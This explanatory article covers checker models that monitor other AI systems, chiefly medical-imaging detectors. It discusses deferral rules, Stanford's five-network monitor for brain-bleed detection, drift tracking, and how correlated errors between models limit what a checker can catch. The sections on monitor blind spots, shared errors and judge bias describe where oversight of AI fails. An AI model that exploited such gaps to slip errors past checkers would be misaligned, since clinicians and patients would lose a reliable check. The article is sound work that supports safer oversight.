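# Using separate AI models to check the outputs of other AI systems

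## What a checker model is and how its value is measured

A checker model is an AI system that judges whether to trust the output of another AI system, the primary model. In a hospital, the primary model might be software that reads chest X-rays and marks each one as showing pneumonia or not. The checker receives the same X-ray and the primary model's answer, and flags the X-ray if the answer looks wrong. A doctor then reviews the flagged X-rays, and the rest go through as usual.

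Checkers are useful to hospitals because doctors use the primary model's answer before anyone knows the ground truth, meaning the correct answer. The ground truth may become known days later, from a laboratory result, or never. Having a doctor reread every X-ray would catch many of the mistakes, but it would use up the time the software was supposed to save. A checker is an imperfect substitute that takes less of doctors' time. Many tools might need one, as *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration's list included 1,016 AI-enabled devices in March 2025.

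Checkers fail in two ways. A missed error is a wrong output that the checker lets through, and a false alarm is a correct output that it flags. Some missed errors are shared errors, where both models are wrong on the same case.

### Kinds of checker

Checkers differ in the information they receive. Many use the primary model's input and output, as in the X-ray example. Others compare an output with source documents. For example, a language model can compare an AI-written discharge summary with the patient's notes and look for statements that the notes do not support. A checker can also examine the primary model as a whole by sending it many queries, such as descriptions of invented patients who differ only in age, and looking for a pattern in the answers. This works even on a black-box model, whose inputs and outputs are visible but whose weights, training data and internal scores are not.

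Checkers also differ in what they may do about a doubtful output. A checker may attach a score to it, explain what seems wrong, route the case to a person, or block the output. False alarms do more harm as these powers grow, since a needless warning takes a doctor a few seconds but a needless block can delay treatment. Carvalho (2023), in *Safety Monitoring for Machine Learning in Critical Applications*, built monitors for the blocking role. They enforce what engineers call fail-silent behaviour, which means the system withholds doubtful predictions so that the ones it releases are probably correct. A person still has to read any X-ray for which the software withholds its prediction.

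Checks can also be done in real time, before anyone acts on the output, or retrospectively, to measure how the primary model is doing overall. Guan and colleagues give an example of a fault that suits a retrospective check. A model from a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis may underestimate the risk in a hospital where 20% do. No single patient's score would look odd, but a few months of outcomes would reveal the underestimate.

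### The origin in safety engineering

The idea is older than modern AI. Safety engineers have long used an arrangement called doer/checker, in which a complex component does the work and a simpler one can stop it. Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, a position paper from 2008, describes the principle as "using simplicity to control complexity" and illustrates it with sorting a list. Suppose engineers have a fast sorting program that they cannot prove correct and a slow one that they can. They let the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any. When it finishes, a short routine checks the order in one pass. If the order is wrong, or if the fast program doesn't finish before a timer runs out, the slow program sorts the list. The combined system therefore always returns a correctly sorted list, whatever errors the fast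 program makes.

Such a complete test is rarely possible for an aircraft or a car, because no quick routine can establish that a steering command is the right one. Sha's Simplex architecture uses a narrower test, rejecting a command if carrying it out would take the vehicle outside its stability margin. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has an elaborate flight controller and a second one based on the simpler, well-understood control laws of the 747. The elaborate controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the simpler one can stabilise.

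Researchers on self-driving cars adopted the pattern. In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (2016), Koopman and Wagner recommended separating the most complex driving functions from simpler safety functions that monitor them. The certified control project at MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, relies on the fact that checking a solution often takes far less work than finding one.

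Judging an X-ray reading takes about as much skill as producing it, and no simple test confirms "no pneumonia" the way one pass down a list confirms that it is in order. The checker in medicine is therefore usually another learned model, which makes mistakes of its own. Sha's proof of correctness can't be achieved for such a model, so buyers have to rely on measured error rates.

### How the main technical kinds work

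The simplest checker is a second model that does the same task. The system flags cases where the two answers differ. This method needs only another model of reasonable quality, not a record of past errors. It fails when both models make the same mistake, because their agreement then looks like confirmation.

A different approach is to train a model to predict the primary model's errors. Developers run the primary model on cases with known answers, record the size of each error, and train an "error estimator" to predict that size from the input alone. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) explain in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* why this can be easier than the original task. If the primary model does well in general but badly on one group of cases, the estimator only has to recognise that group. For their purpose, the estimator also doesn't need to predict the size of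 each error accurately, as long as it ranks most cases with large errors above most cases with small ones.

The researchers tested this on four datasets, covering house prices, bicycle hire, credit and health. The estimators were poor at predicting exact errors, explaining less than 30% of the variation, but they caught between 40% and 90% of the high-error cases. Usually at least three quarters of the cases they flagged did have high errors. Two features of the experiment helped. The researchers had deliberately removed most of the training data for certain groups, which gave the primary models weak spots that an estimator could learn. The method also allows up to half of all cases to count as "high error", and common events are much easier to flag correctly than rare ones. The system is meant to monitor the primary model's overall performance rather than judge each case. It tracks the share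 of suspect cases over time and raises an alarm when that share rises above its old level.

The primary model looks for the label *y* that best fits an image *x*, while a generative checker estimates how likely the image is if the label is true. *Deep Verifier Networks* (Che, Liu and colleagues, 2019) estimates this likelihood, *p*(*x*|*y*), and rejects the pair if it falls below a threshold. The verifier network compresses the image into a short code and rebuilds it from the code and the label. Such a network can put everything into the code and ignore the label, so training penalizes information about the label in the code. The method is particularly well suited to detecting deliberate attacks. If someone alters a few pixels so that a classifier calls a dog a cat, the picture still looks like a dog, so its likelihood given the label "cat" is very low.

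Che and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of ordinary images pass. When the verifier checked a classifier for small photographs of ten kinds of object and animal, it rejected 96.4% of pictures of house numbers, which belonged to none of the ten kinds. That is a strong result, but the hospital's problem is harder because a faint pneumonia that the primary model overlooked may look typical of a healthy chest. The likelihood would then do little to reveal the error.

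The simplest kind of checker, technically, is a rule that uses the AI's confidence score to decide whether to accept its answer or defer to a clinician. The best-known example is CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), from Google and DeepMind, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. Google DeepMind's *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* lists three things CoDoC needs for each past case: the primary model's score between 0 and 1, the clinician's reading, and the correct answer. A few hundred such cases are typically enough, and CoDoC never receives the image.

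*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022), the preprint of that work, describes the method. It uses past cases to estimate whether the clinician or the AI does better at each confidence score, and smooths the estimates so that a few patients cannot determine the cut-offs. CoDoC defers to the clinician at the scores where the clinician does better. A single setting controls how much a missed disease counts relative to a needless recall. Because the rule uses only the confidence score, a hospital can apply it to a product that it has no right or means to modify.

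On past mammograms from 25,856 British women, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than the standard practice of two readers with arbitration. It found as many cancers and cut clinicians' workload by 66%. In tuberculosis screening, CoDoC improved on both the AI and the clinicians for three of five commercial X-ray tools. Dvijotham and colleagues showed that for the other two, no rule based on confidence scores could have achieved a significant gain. A confidence score helps only if it separates the cases where the AI is more accurate from those where the clinician is. Google DeepMind called the work theoretical because all the data were historic and no clinician worked with the system.

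CoDoC belongs to a longer line of research on "learning to defer". Before CoDoC, Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022) showed in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* how much the rule for when to defer matters. Their method for diagnosing fluid around the lungs sent 36% of patients to a human expert, while an earlier method sent 69% for the same diagnostic performance. A later study of liver scarring, *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, discusses CoDoC and uses a similar decision model, which reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by between 73.7% and 92.0%.

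### Measuring a checker

Three numbers describe how well a checker works:

- Sensitivity is the share of the primary model's wrong outputs that the checker flags.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of the primary model's correct outputs that the checker flags.
- The share of flags that are right, which statisticians call the positive predictive value, is the number of flags on wrong outputs divided by the number of all flags.

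Doctors generally use "sensitivity" for the share of sick patients that a test finds. A checker's sensitivity is the share of errors it finds, whether those errors are about sick or healthy patients.

A checker that flags outputs at the slightest doubt catches more errors, which raises its sensitivity, but it also flags more correct outputs, which raises its false-alarm rate. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes the same trade-off in automated vehicles, weighing a monitor's "safety gain" against its "availability cost", the performance the system loses when the monitor intervenes. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) reports that the trade-off remained when different types of monitor were combined in experiments on camera-based aircraft landing. The combined safety gain was close to the sum of their separate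 gains, but the availability cost also rose.

How seriously a doctor should take a flag depends on how often the primary model is wrong, as well as on the checker's sensitivity and false-alarm rate. For example, a checker with 80% sensitivity and a 5% false-alarm rate might check two primary models' readings of the same 1,000 X-rays.

| Out of 1,000 X-rays | Primary model wrong 10% of the time | Primary model wrong 1% of the time |
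|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 100 | 10 |
| Wrong outputs flagged | 80 | 8 |
| Missed errors | 20 | 2 |
| False alarms | 45 | about 50 |
| Share of flags that are right | 64% | about 14% |

With the weaker primary model, the checker flags 80 of the 100 errors and 45 (5%) of the 900 correct outputs, so nearly two-thirds of its flags are right. The better model makes only 10 errors, and the checker flags 8 of them. It also flags about 50 (5%) of the 990 correct outputs, so only about one flag in seven is right, even though the checker is the same.

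If *e* is the primary model's error rate, *s* the checker's sensitivity and *f* its false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is *se* / (*se* + *f*(1 − *e*)). If *s* and *f* stay the same, false alarms make up a larger share of flags as *e* shrinks. The same effect occurs in medical screening, where most positive results can be false, even from a good test, when few of the people tested have the disease (low prevalence).

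So a better primary model makes each flag less reliable. The checker in the example still removes four errors in five, but the hospital now needs about seven second looks per error caught, up from fewer than two. A doctor who finds nothing wrong behind six flags out of seven may well stop reading them closely. For 64% of flags to be correct again, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.45%. Published tests often allow far higher rates. Carvalho compared monitors at false-alarm rates of up to 15%. At 15%, the checker in the example would raise almost 150 false alarms while catching 8 of the better model's errors.

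The example also assumes that sensitivity stays at 80% when the primary model improves. It may not, because the remaining errors can be harder to detect. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested this with a simulated car driven by a neural network. A separate monitor used laser distance measurements to trigger emergency braking. They paired the same monitor with five successive versions of the driver and measured the share of the driver's crashes it prevented, which is close to sensitivity. In the lightest traffic, further training cut the driver's own crash rate from 0.50 per kilometre in the second version to 0.29 in the fifth, but the share of crashes the monitor prevented fell from 76% to 57%. As a result, driver and monitor together crashed slightly more often, 0.125 times per kilometre with the fifth version compared with 0.120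 with the second. With twice as many vehicles on the road, the better driver had 26% fewer crashes by itself but 18% more with the monitor.

The simulated car drove very badly throughout, and Terrosi and colleagues present their figures as proof that the effect can occur, without estimating how common it is. They recommend testing the two components together after every change to the one that learns. A hospital following this advice would remeasure a checker's sensitivity each time the vendor updates the primary model.

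## Five models that check a brain-bleed detector

Bleeding inside the skull is a medical emergency, and several companies sell software that looks for it on CT scans of the head. Such a detector may show the radiologist only whether it found a bleed, not how reliable that result is. Fang, Johnston and colleagues at Stanford University built a checker to provide that missing information. They described it in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, which came out as a preprint in May 2025 and in *npj Digital Medicine* that October. Their Ensembled Monitoring Model (EMM) extends the simplest method of checking from one extra model to five, and counts how many of them agree with the detector.

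### How the five networks vote

All five models are convolutional neural networks, a standard design for recognising images. Two are from the ResNet family and three are from the DenseNet family. The researchers took networks already trained on ordinary photographs, adapted them to three-dimensional scans, and trained each one separately to do the same task as the detector, deciding whether a scan shows a bleed. For training they used 18,370 labelled head scans from a public competition that the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) held in 2019. About 41% of those scans showed a bleed.

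A new scan goes to the detector and to all five networks at the same time. Each network processes the scan in overlapping blocks of 30 slices, averages its estimated probability of a bleed, and outputs yes or no. The EMM then counts how many of the five outputs match the detector's. The method works on a black-box product and doesn't require the correct answer for the new scan.

The count ranges from zero to five. With advice from radiologists, the researchers turned it into three levels of confidence, shown as green, yellow or red.

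| Confidence in the detector's answer | Detector reports a bleed | Detector reports no bleed |
|---|---|---|
| Increased (green) | All 5 networks agree | All 5 networks agree |
| Similar (yellow) | 3 or 4 agree | 1 to 4 agree |
| Decreased (red) | 0 to 2 agree | None agree |

The levels are relative to the detector's average accuracy, so yellow means the radiologist should trust the answer as much as usual. Red means the radiologist should set the answer aside and read the scan in the ordinary way. A negative answer turns red only if all five networks contradict it. When the researchers tried a looser rule that turned negative answers red even if one or two networks supported them, needless reviews increased.

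The researchers chose the cut-offs by looking at the detector's accuracy at each level of agreement. The preprint describes only one set of test scans, so they seem to have used the same scans to choose the cut-offs and to measure the results. This tends to overstate a checker's performance, so a hospital would probably see somewhat worse figures on its own patients.

### Results on 2,919 scans

The 2,919 test scans came from the researchers' own institution, and 1,315 of them showed a bleed. The EMM checked two primary models on these scans. One was an FDA-cleared commercial product whose maker does not disclose its design or training data. The other was an open-source program that had come second in the RSNA competition. The researchers retrained the open-source program on half of the competition's scans and trained the EMM on the other half, so that the two shared no training scans. They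 could not rule out shared scans between the EMM and the commercial product. The balance of gains and false alarms was similar for both primary models, and the figures below are for the commercial one.

| | All 5 networks agreed with the detector | At least 1 network disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Detector right | 1,479 | 848 |
| Detector wrong | 138 | 454 |

Fang and colleagues emphasise that the EMM failed alongside the detector in only 4% of cases, and Stanford Medicine's announcement of the study, *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions*, repeats the figure. The 4% (4.7% before rounding) is the 138 scans in the bottom left of the table as a share of all 2,919 scans. But the detector was right on 2,327 of the 2,919, so there was no error to find in those. All five networks agreed with 138 of the detector's 592 errors, or 23%.

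Agreement among the five networks is still informative. The detector was wrong on 20% of all scans, on 8.5% of those where all five networks agreed with it, and on 35% of those where at least one disagreed.

Most of the errors were missed bleeds. The detector reported a bleed on 843 scans and was wrong about 60 of them. It reported no bleed on 2,076 scans and was wrong about 532, so it missed 40% of all the bleeds in the test. Other products have done as badly. Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026) ran three FDA-cleared detectors on 3,902 emergency scans from a Stockholm hospital (*Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*). Two found only 61% and 64% of the bleeds, while the third, made by Aidoc, found 90%.

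All five networks also missed 117 of the 532 bleeds that the detector overlooked. In 21 other cases, the detector and all five networks reported a bleed that was not there. These shared errors mostly involved very faint bleeds or features that look like blood on a scan, such as calcifications and tumours. Fang and colleagues warn that full agreement on a wrong answer could give doctors false confidence.

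To find out what makes the networks agree, they also annotated 281 scans by hand and applied Shapley analysis, which divides the credit for an outcome among the features that might explain it. On scans with a bleed, the bleed's volume mattered most, and larger bleeds produced more agreement. On scans without one, the main factors were the size of the brain, the patient's age and the rotation of the image. The EMM therefore confirms large bleeds most strongly, and a radiologist is unlikely to miss those anyway.

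### Gains and false alarms at different prevalences

In the test set, 45% of scans showed a bleed, far more than in most clinics, and how often a green light is wrong depends on this share. Suppose that only 50 of 1,000 scans show a bleed. The test results imply that the detector and all five networks would agree on a bleed in about 24 of those 50 scans, and in about 12 of the scans that have none. So when they all agree, a positive result would be wrong about one time in three, and a negative result less than 1% of the time.

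The researchers resampled their test scans to imitate settings where 30%, 15% or 5% of scans show a bleed. They then calculated how much accuracy would improve if a radiologist reread every scan with a red flag and always got it right.

| | 30% prevalence | 15% prevalence | 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive results: relative gain in accuracy | 4.7% | 11% | 38% |
| Positive results: false alarms | 0.89% | 0.45% | 0.14% |
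| Negative results: relative gain in accuracy | 3.4% | 1.4% | 0.41% |
| Negative results: false alarms | 1.1% | 1.3% | 1.4% |

Fang and colleagues compared each gain with the false-alarm rate and concluded that flags on positive results are worthwhile at every prevalence, while flags on negative results are worthwhile only at 30% prevalence. But the gains and false-alarm rates are not comparable. Each gain is relative to the detector's accuracy among its positive results or among its negative ones, while the false-alarm rates make sense only as shares of all scans, because the rates for positive results fall in proportion to the number of bleeds.

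Counting scans instead of percentages puts both on the same footing. At 5% prevalence, the detector would correctly report a bleed on about 30 of 1,000 scans and wrongly report one on about 36, so roughly 46% of its positive results would be right. A relative gain of 38% raises that to 63%, which amounts to 11 wrong results caught. A false-alarm rate of 0.14% is one or two needless reviews. The same calculation for the other cases gives approximately these numbers:

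| Out of 1,000 scans | 30% prevalence | 15% prevalence | 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong positive results flagged | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| False alarms on positive results | 9 | 4–5 | 1 |
| Wrong negative results flagged | 23 | 11 | 4 |
| False alarms on negative results | 11 | 13 | 14 |
| Errors without a red flag | 116 | 71 | 41 |

Flags are more reliable where the detector's errors are more common. In a clinic with few bleeds, a large share of the detector's positive results are wrong and nearly all its negative results are right. At 5% prevalence, about nine in ten flags on positive results are right, compared with about one in five on negative results. At 30% prevalence, about two-thirds of flags on negative results are right. Only about half of those on positive results are right, although the published percentages (4.7% against 0.89%) suggest a fivefold advantage.

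A larger weakness, shown in the last row, is that red flags catch only 21% to 27% of the detector's errors. In the original test set, more than half of the errors were marked yellow, meaning the radiologist should trust the detector as much as usual.

A hospital might judge that finding 4 overlooked bleeds is worth 14 needless reviews, since another look at a scan takes a radiologist a little time and an overlooked bleed can be fatal. But the calculation exaggerates the benefit because it compares the detector alone with the detector plus a perfect reader. Radiologists already read every scan and would find some of those bleeds without a flag.

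The preprint contains a slip about its negative results at low prevalence. Fang and colleagues wrote there that false alarms of 1.3% and 1.4% "did not exceed" gains of 1.4% and 0.41%, respectively, although 1.4% is more than three times 0.41% and they had just limited the benefit to 30% prevalence. Stanford Medicine's account of the published study reported the opposite, that needless reviews outweighed the gains at lower prevalence. Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) wrote in a policy brief, *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, that they often do. Counted in scans, needless reviews clearly outnumber the gains at 5% prevalence, while the two are nearly equal at 15%.

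The flags on negative results would be most useful for patients already admitted to hospital. In the preprint's count of 8,935 recent scans, bleeds appeared on 35% of inpatient scans, 9% of outpatient scans and 6.5% of emergency scans. Järlevi and colleagues likewise found bleeds on only 4.5% of their emergency scans, so an emergency department should expect results closer to the 5% column. However, Stanford Medicine associates the gain on negative results with emergency departments, and Carey's report for the trade site AuntMinnie, *Stanford AIDE lab proposes radiology AI safety monitoring model*, gives 30% as the prevalence in emergency settings. The preprint lists the settings in the same order, which contradicts its own count.

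### How much data and how many networks

A hospital that wanted an EMM for another disease would have to train new networks, so the researchers measured how much training was necessary. They scored each version on two curves. One plots the share of errors that are flagged against the share of flags that are right. The other plots the share of correct results left unflagged against the share of unflagged results that are correct. The scores do not depend on the cut-off for a flag.

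They trained versions of the EMM on 918, 4,592, 9,185 and 18,370 scans. More data generally helped, but with diminishing returns. The gains levelled off at about 10,000 scans according to the preprint, but at a quarter of the full set, or 4,592, according to the 2026 policy brief and Carey. Adding networks also helped. The score for catching errors rose as the number of networks increased from one to four and then stayed about the same, while the score for unflagged results kept rising up to five networks.

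Larger networks generally did best when trained on all the data but worst when trained on only 918 scans. At 5% prevalence, small networks trained on 918 scans beat every other combination of network size and training data in that comparison. Fang and colleagues suggest that the large networks had adapted too closely to training data in which 41% of scans showed a bleed. A hospital where few scans show a bleed would need to test its networks at its own prevalence before paying for larger ones.

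Labelled scans are likely to be the main obstacle. The RSNA competition's licence allows only academic and non-commercial use, so a company could not sell an EMM trained on those scans. The researchers expect language models to reduce the labelling work by extracting labels from old radiology reports. A hospital could instead buy several finished detectors and compare their outputs. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025), which used language models to monitor a commercial bleed detector, describes the cost of checking it with several imaging models as prohibitive. Hospitals that train their own networks avoid the detectors' licence fees, but many lack the necessary staff and computers.

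### What the study did not test

The study's most important omission is that no radiologist read scans with the coloured levels on the screen. It therefore cannot show whether the flags help radiologists find more bleeds or read faster. It also cannot show whether radiologists would start ignoring red flags after a run of false alarms, or look less carefully at scans marked green.

The preprint's abstract says that the EMM helps to improve the overall performance of AI tools. The journal version's abstract says instead that it can help physicians recognise low-confidence cases, which is a more modest claim and closer to what the study measured. Both abstracts also credit the EMM with reducing radiologists' cognitive burden, which the study did not measure.

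Research on chest X-rays gives some reason to worry about green lights. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) asked four readers at each of two NHS trusts to accept or reject the findings of commercial AI tools. Each reader judged 180 X-rays in ten sessions over three months. The acceptance rate stayed stable at one trust but rose over time at the other. The researchers take the rise as a sign of growing automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it properly. Because the study did not score the answers against ground truth, the rise could also mean that readers had learned when the tools were reliable. If it was automation bias, having five networks confirm a wrong answer would probably make it worse.

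In the policy brief, Fang and colleagues also report that the EMM's performance differs by sex, age and race. They attribute this to some groups being scarce in the training data or to differences between the training and test populations. They give no figures, so a hospital cannot tell from the brief which patients would get less reliable flags or how large the gap is. They say the findings likely generalise to other clinical uses, but all the test scans came from one institution and concerned one condition.

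### Monitoring a detector over months

Fang and colleagues suggest using the EMM retrospectively as well as on single scans, by tracking the level of agreement each day, week or month. A sudden change might mean that a new scanner or a different mix of patients has made the detector less accurate. They did not test this, but an earlier study tried a similar idea on chest X-rays.

In *New Epochs in AI Supervision* (2023), Venugopal, Gupta and colleagues at CARPL.ai, a company in New Delhi, studied three commercial products that look for consolidation, the cloudy areas that pneumonia causes on X-rays. They treated one product, AI1, as the primary model and the other two, AI2 and AI3, as checkers. They ran all three on 3,993 past X-rays from one clinic and compared the results month by month.

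Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which expresses how much two probability distributions differ. If *P* and *Q* are the distributions of two products' scores over a month, and *M* is the average of the two, then

JS(*P*, *Q*) = ½ KL(*P*‖*M*) + ½ KL(*Q*‖*M*), where KL(*P*‖*M*) = Σ *P*(*x*) log(*P*(*x*)/*M*(*x*)).

The result is zero if the distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The researchers treated values up to 0.20 as acceptable.

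| Period | AI1 and AI2 | AI1 and AI3 | AI2 and AI3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August–October 2019 | 0.116 | 0.547 | 0.590 |
| February–May 2020 | 0.094–0.143 | 0.514–0.538 | 0.568–0.609 |
| June 2020 | 0.272 | 0.173 | 0.228 |

Until May 2020, AI1 and AI2 gave similar results and AI3 differed sharply. In June, during the first wave of COVID-19, AI1's results moved away from AI2's and towards AI3's. Under this method, a smaller divergence is taken as a sign of better accuracy, so AI1 appeared to have become less accurate when compared with AI2 but more accurate when compared with AI3. Venugopal and colleagues suspect that AI3 had been reporting consolidation too often all along, and that its answers looked right once the pandemic made consolidation common, but they had no ground truth to confirm this.

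They also compared each product's results with its own from the month before. The results of all three changed abruptly in June, with divergences between 0.435 and 0.505, up from at most 0.183 in earlier months. An alarm then would have been justified, but the clinic could not have determined from it whether the products had got worse or the patients had changed.

Comparing monthly distributions can also miss disagreements about individual patients. If two products each reported consolidation on 10 of 100 X-rays, with the same spread of scores, their divergence would be zero even if they picked entirely different patients. The EMM compares answers scan by scan, so it would register every such disagreement. Running several commercial products is also expensive because, as Venugopal and colleagues note, their makers charge for each image.

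### Later work from the Stanford group

Stanford's AI Development and Evaluation (AIDE) Lab, which developed the EMM, has since announced a research partnership with Radiology Partners, a large US radiology practice, to develop monitoring methods. The lab has also developed two other checkers that don't require a set of networks trained to do the detector's job.

One of them looks for overlooked bleeds. As Carey reported in *Model monitors radiology AI tools for potential failures*, a preview of a conference talk in December 2025, the group trained a model on its own CT scans and the accompanying radiology reports. The model turns each scan into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar scans close together. The checker then measures how far a new scan lies from past scans that the detector correctly called negative. A large distance suggests that the detector has missed something.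 The commercial detector in this test found 64% of bleeds, missing 206 of 567. Adding the checker raised the share to 75% at one setting and 81% at another, recovering roughly a third to a half of the missed bleeds. The EMM's red flag catches only about a fifth of missed bleeds, but the two tests used different scans, and Carey describes the extra false positives only as "moderate", so these results do not show which checker is better.

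The other checker is the detector itself, rerun on altered copies of each scan. In *Improving Calibration of Black-Box Radiology AI Using Test-Time Augmentation*, Le, Paschali and colleagues (2026) make 18 copies, with changes such as slight rotation, blurring or added noise. They combine the detector's probabilities for these copies with the original one, giving more weight to the alterations that proved most informative on a set of labelled scans. The detector's yes-or-no answer can change only if the combined probability indicates clearly higher confidence than the original.

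The aim is better calibration, meaning that when the detector gives scans an 80% probability of a bleed, about 80% of them should have one. The average gap between the stated probability and the actual frequency fell from 5.1 to 2.9 percentage points for brain bleeds, and from 23.9 to 10.9 for blood clots in the lungs. The detectors did not get better at telling scans with the condition from scans without it, so the method corrects overconfidence more than it finds errors.

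Le and colleagues tested the method on detectors they had trained themselves and treated as black boxes, not on commercial products. The method also needs a probability for each scan, but some commercial products, including the FDA-cleared detector in the EMM study, give only a yes or no.

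## Whether two models make the same mistakes

A checker that repeats the primary model's task can catch an error only when its answer differs from the primary model's. In the brain-bleed study, all five networks repeated 138 of the detector's errors, so no voting rule could have exposed them. The number of errors the checker misses this way depends on how accurate the two models are and how strongly their errors correlate.

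Suppose that each model is wrong on a share *p* of cases and that *r* is the correlation between their errors. The share of cases on which both are wrong is then

*p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*).

The first term, *p*², is the overlap expected by chance. If the two models shared all their errors, the overlap would be *p*, so it can exceed chance by at most *p* − *p*², or *p*(1 − *p*). A positive *r* is the fraction of this maximum excess that occurs.

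If two models are each wrong on 5% of cases and their errors are independent (*r* = 0), both are wrong on 0.25% of cases. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, both are wrong on about 2.6% of cases, roughly ten times as many.

| Correlation *r* | Both models wrong | Share of the primary model's errors that the checker catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 95% |
| 0.25 | 1.4% | 71% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 48% |
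| 0.75 | 3.8% | 24% |

The last column applies to yes-or-no tasks, where two wrong answers always agree. When two equally accurate models disagree on such a task, the checker is wrong half the time, so half the flags are false alarms whatever the value of *r*. That share falls below half only if the checker is more accurate than the primary model.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general form for two different error rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂:

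*p*₁*p*₂ + *r* · √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) · *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

The share of cases that both models get wrong can't exceed the lower of their two error rates. If one model is wrong in 10% of cases and the other in 5%, both are wrong in 0.5% of cases if their errors are independent, and in 5% at worst.

### Programs written independently

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several people each write a program from the same specification, and the system uses the majority answer. The method's promised reliability depended on the assumption that programs written independently would also fail independently.

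Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Their 27 programmers were students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. Each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the project, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

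Each program was very reliable on its own; six never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of inputs. If the programs had failed independently at those rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight programs failed.

About half of the 45 faults that the researchers found involved more than one program. Four students, for instance, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but not when the computer rounds. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. The shared faults that the researchers first analysed all occurred at both universities, so common teaching does not explain them. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of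 a problem are harder than others and mislead different people in the same way. They also suggested that testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones.

Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one problem. They rejected the reliability figures that assumed independence, but not N-version programming itself. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and the two replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the critics' statements about it were inaccurate. The method has attracted new interest because, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes, language models have made it much cheaper to write many versions of a program.

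### Whether stronger language models err more alike

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, and 71 models on 14,042 questions from HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford. For each pair of models, it measured how often they gave the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong.

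When both models were wrong on HELM, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some of this agreement may come from tempting wrong options, but a checker that compares answers misses the error whatever the cause. This measure complements *r*, which describes how often both models are wrong together but not whether they then give the same answer.

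Two models' wrong answers matched more often if the models came from the same company or had the same architecture, by 2 to 8 percentage points after adjustment for other factors. Wrong answers also matched more often the more accurate the two models were, even if they came from different companies and had different architectures.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that removes the agreement due to accuracy alone. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions, simply because both are usually right. The researchers' measure, CAPA, is

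(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the observed agreement takes into account the probability that each model gives to each option. A score of zero means that two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy, and the difficulty of the questions explained little of the rise.

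Stronger models make more similar mistakes, but they also make fewer. Suppose two older models are each wrong on 20% of cases, with a correlation between their errors of *r* = 0.3, and two newer ones are each wrong on 5%, with *r* = 0.6. Shared errors fall from 8.8% of cases to 3.1%, so the newer pair is safer. But on a yes-or-no task, the newer checker catches only 38% of its partner's errors, compared with 56% for the older one.

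Studies of numerical answers also find high correlations between models' errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports 0.83 for 15 small models making rough estimates of quantities, or about 0.65 with methods that limit the influence of extreme values. These correlations are based on the size and direction of errors, so they cannot be used in the formula for right and wrong answers.

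### Checkers that favour answers like their own

Many checkers judge whether the primary model's answer is right without solving the task themselves. This is called LLM-as-a-judge when the checker is a large language model. Judging this way can add a bias towards answers that resemble the checker's own.

Kim and colleagues simulated the simplest such judge by using one model's answers as the answer key for grading the others. Any wrong answer shared by both models counted as correct. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. They underrated more accurate models, because a right answer was marked wrong whenever the judge's own answer was wrong.

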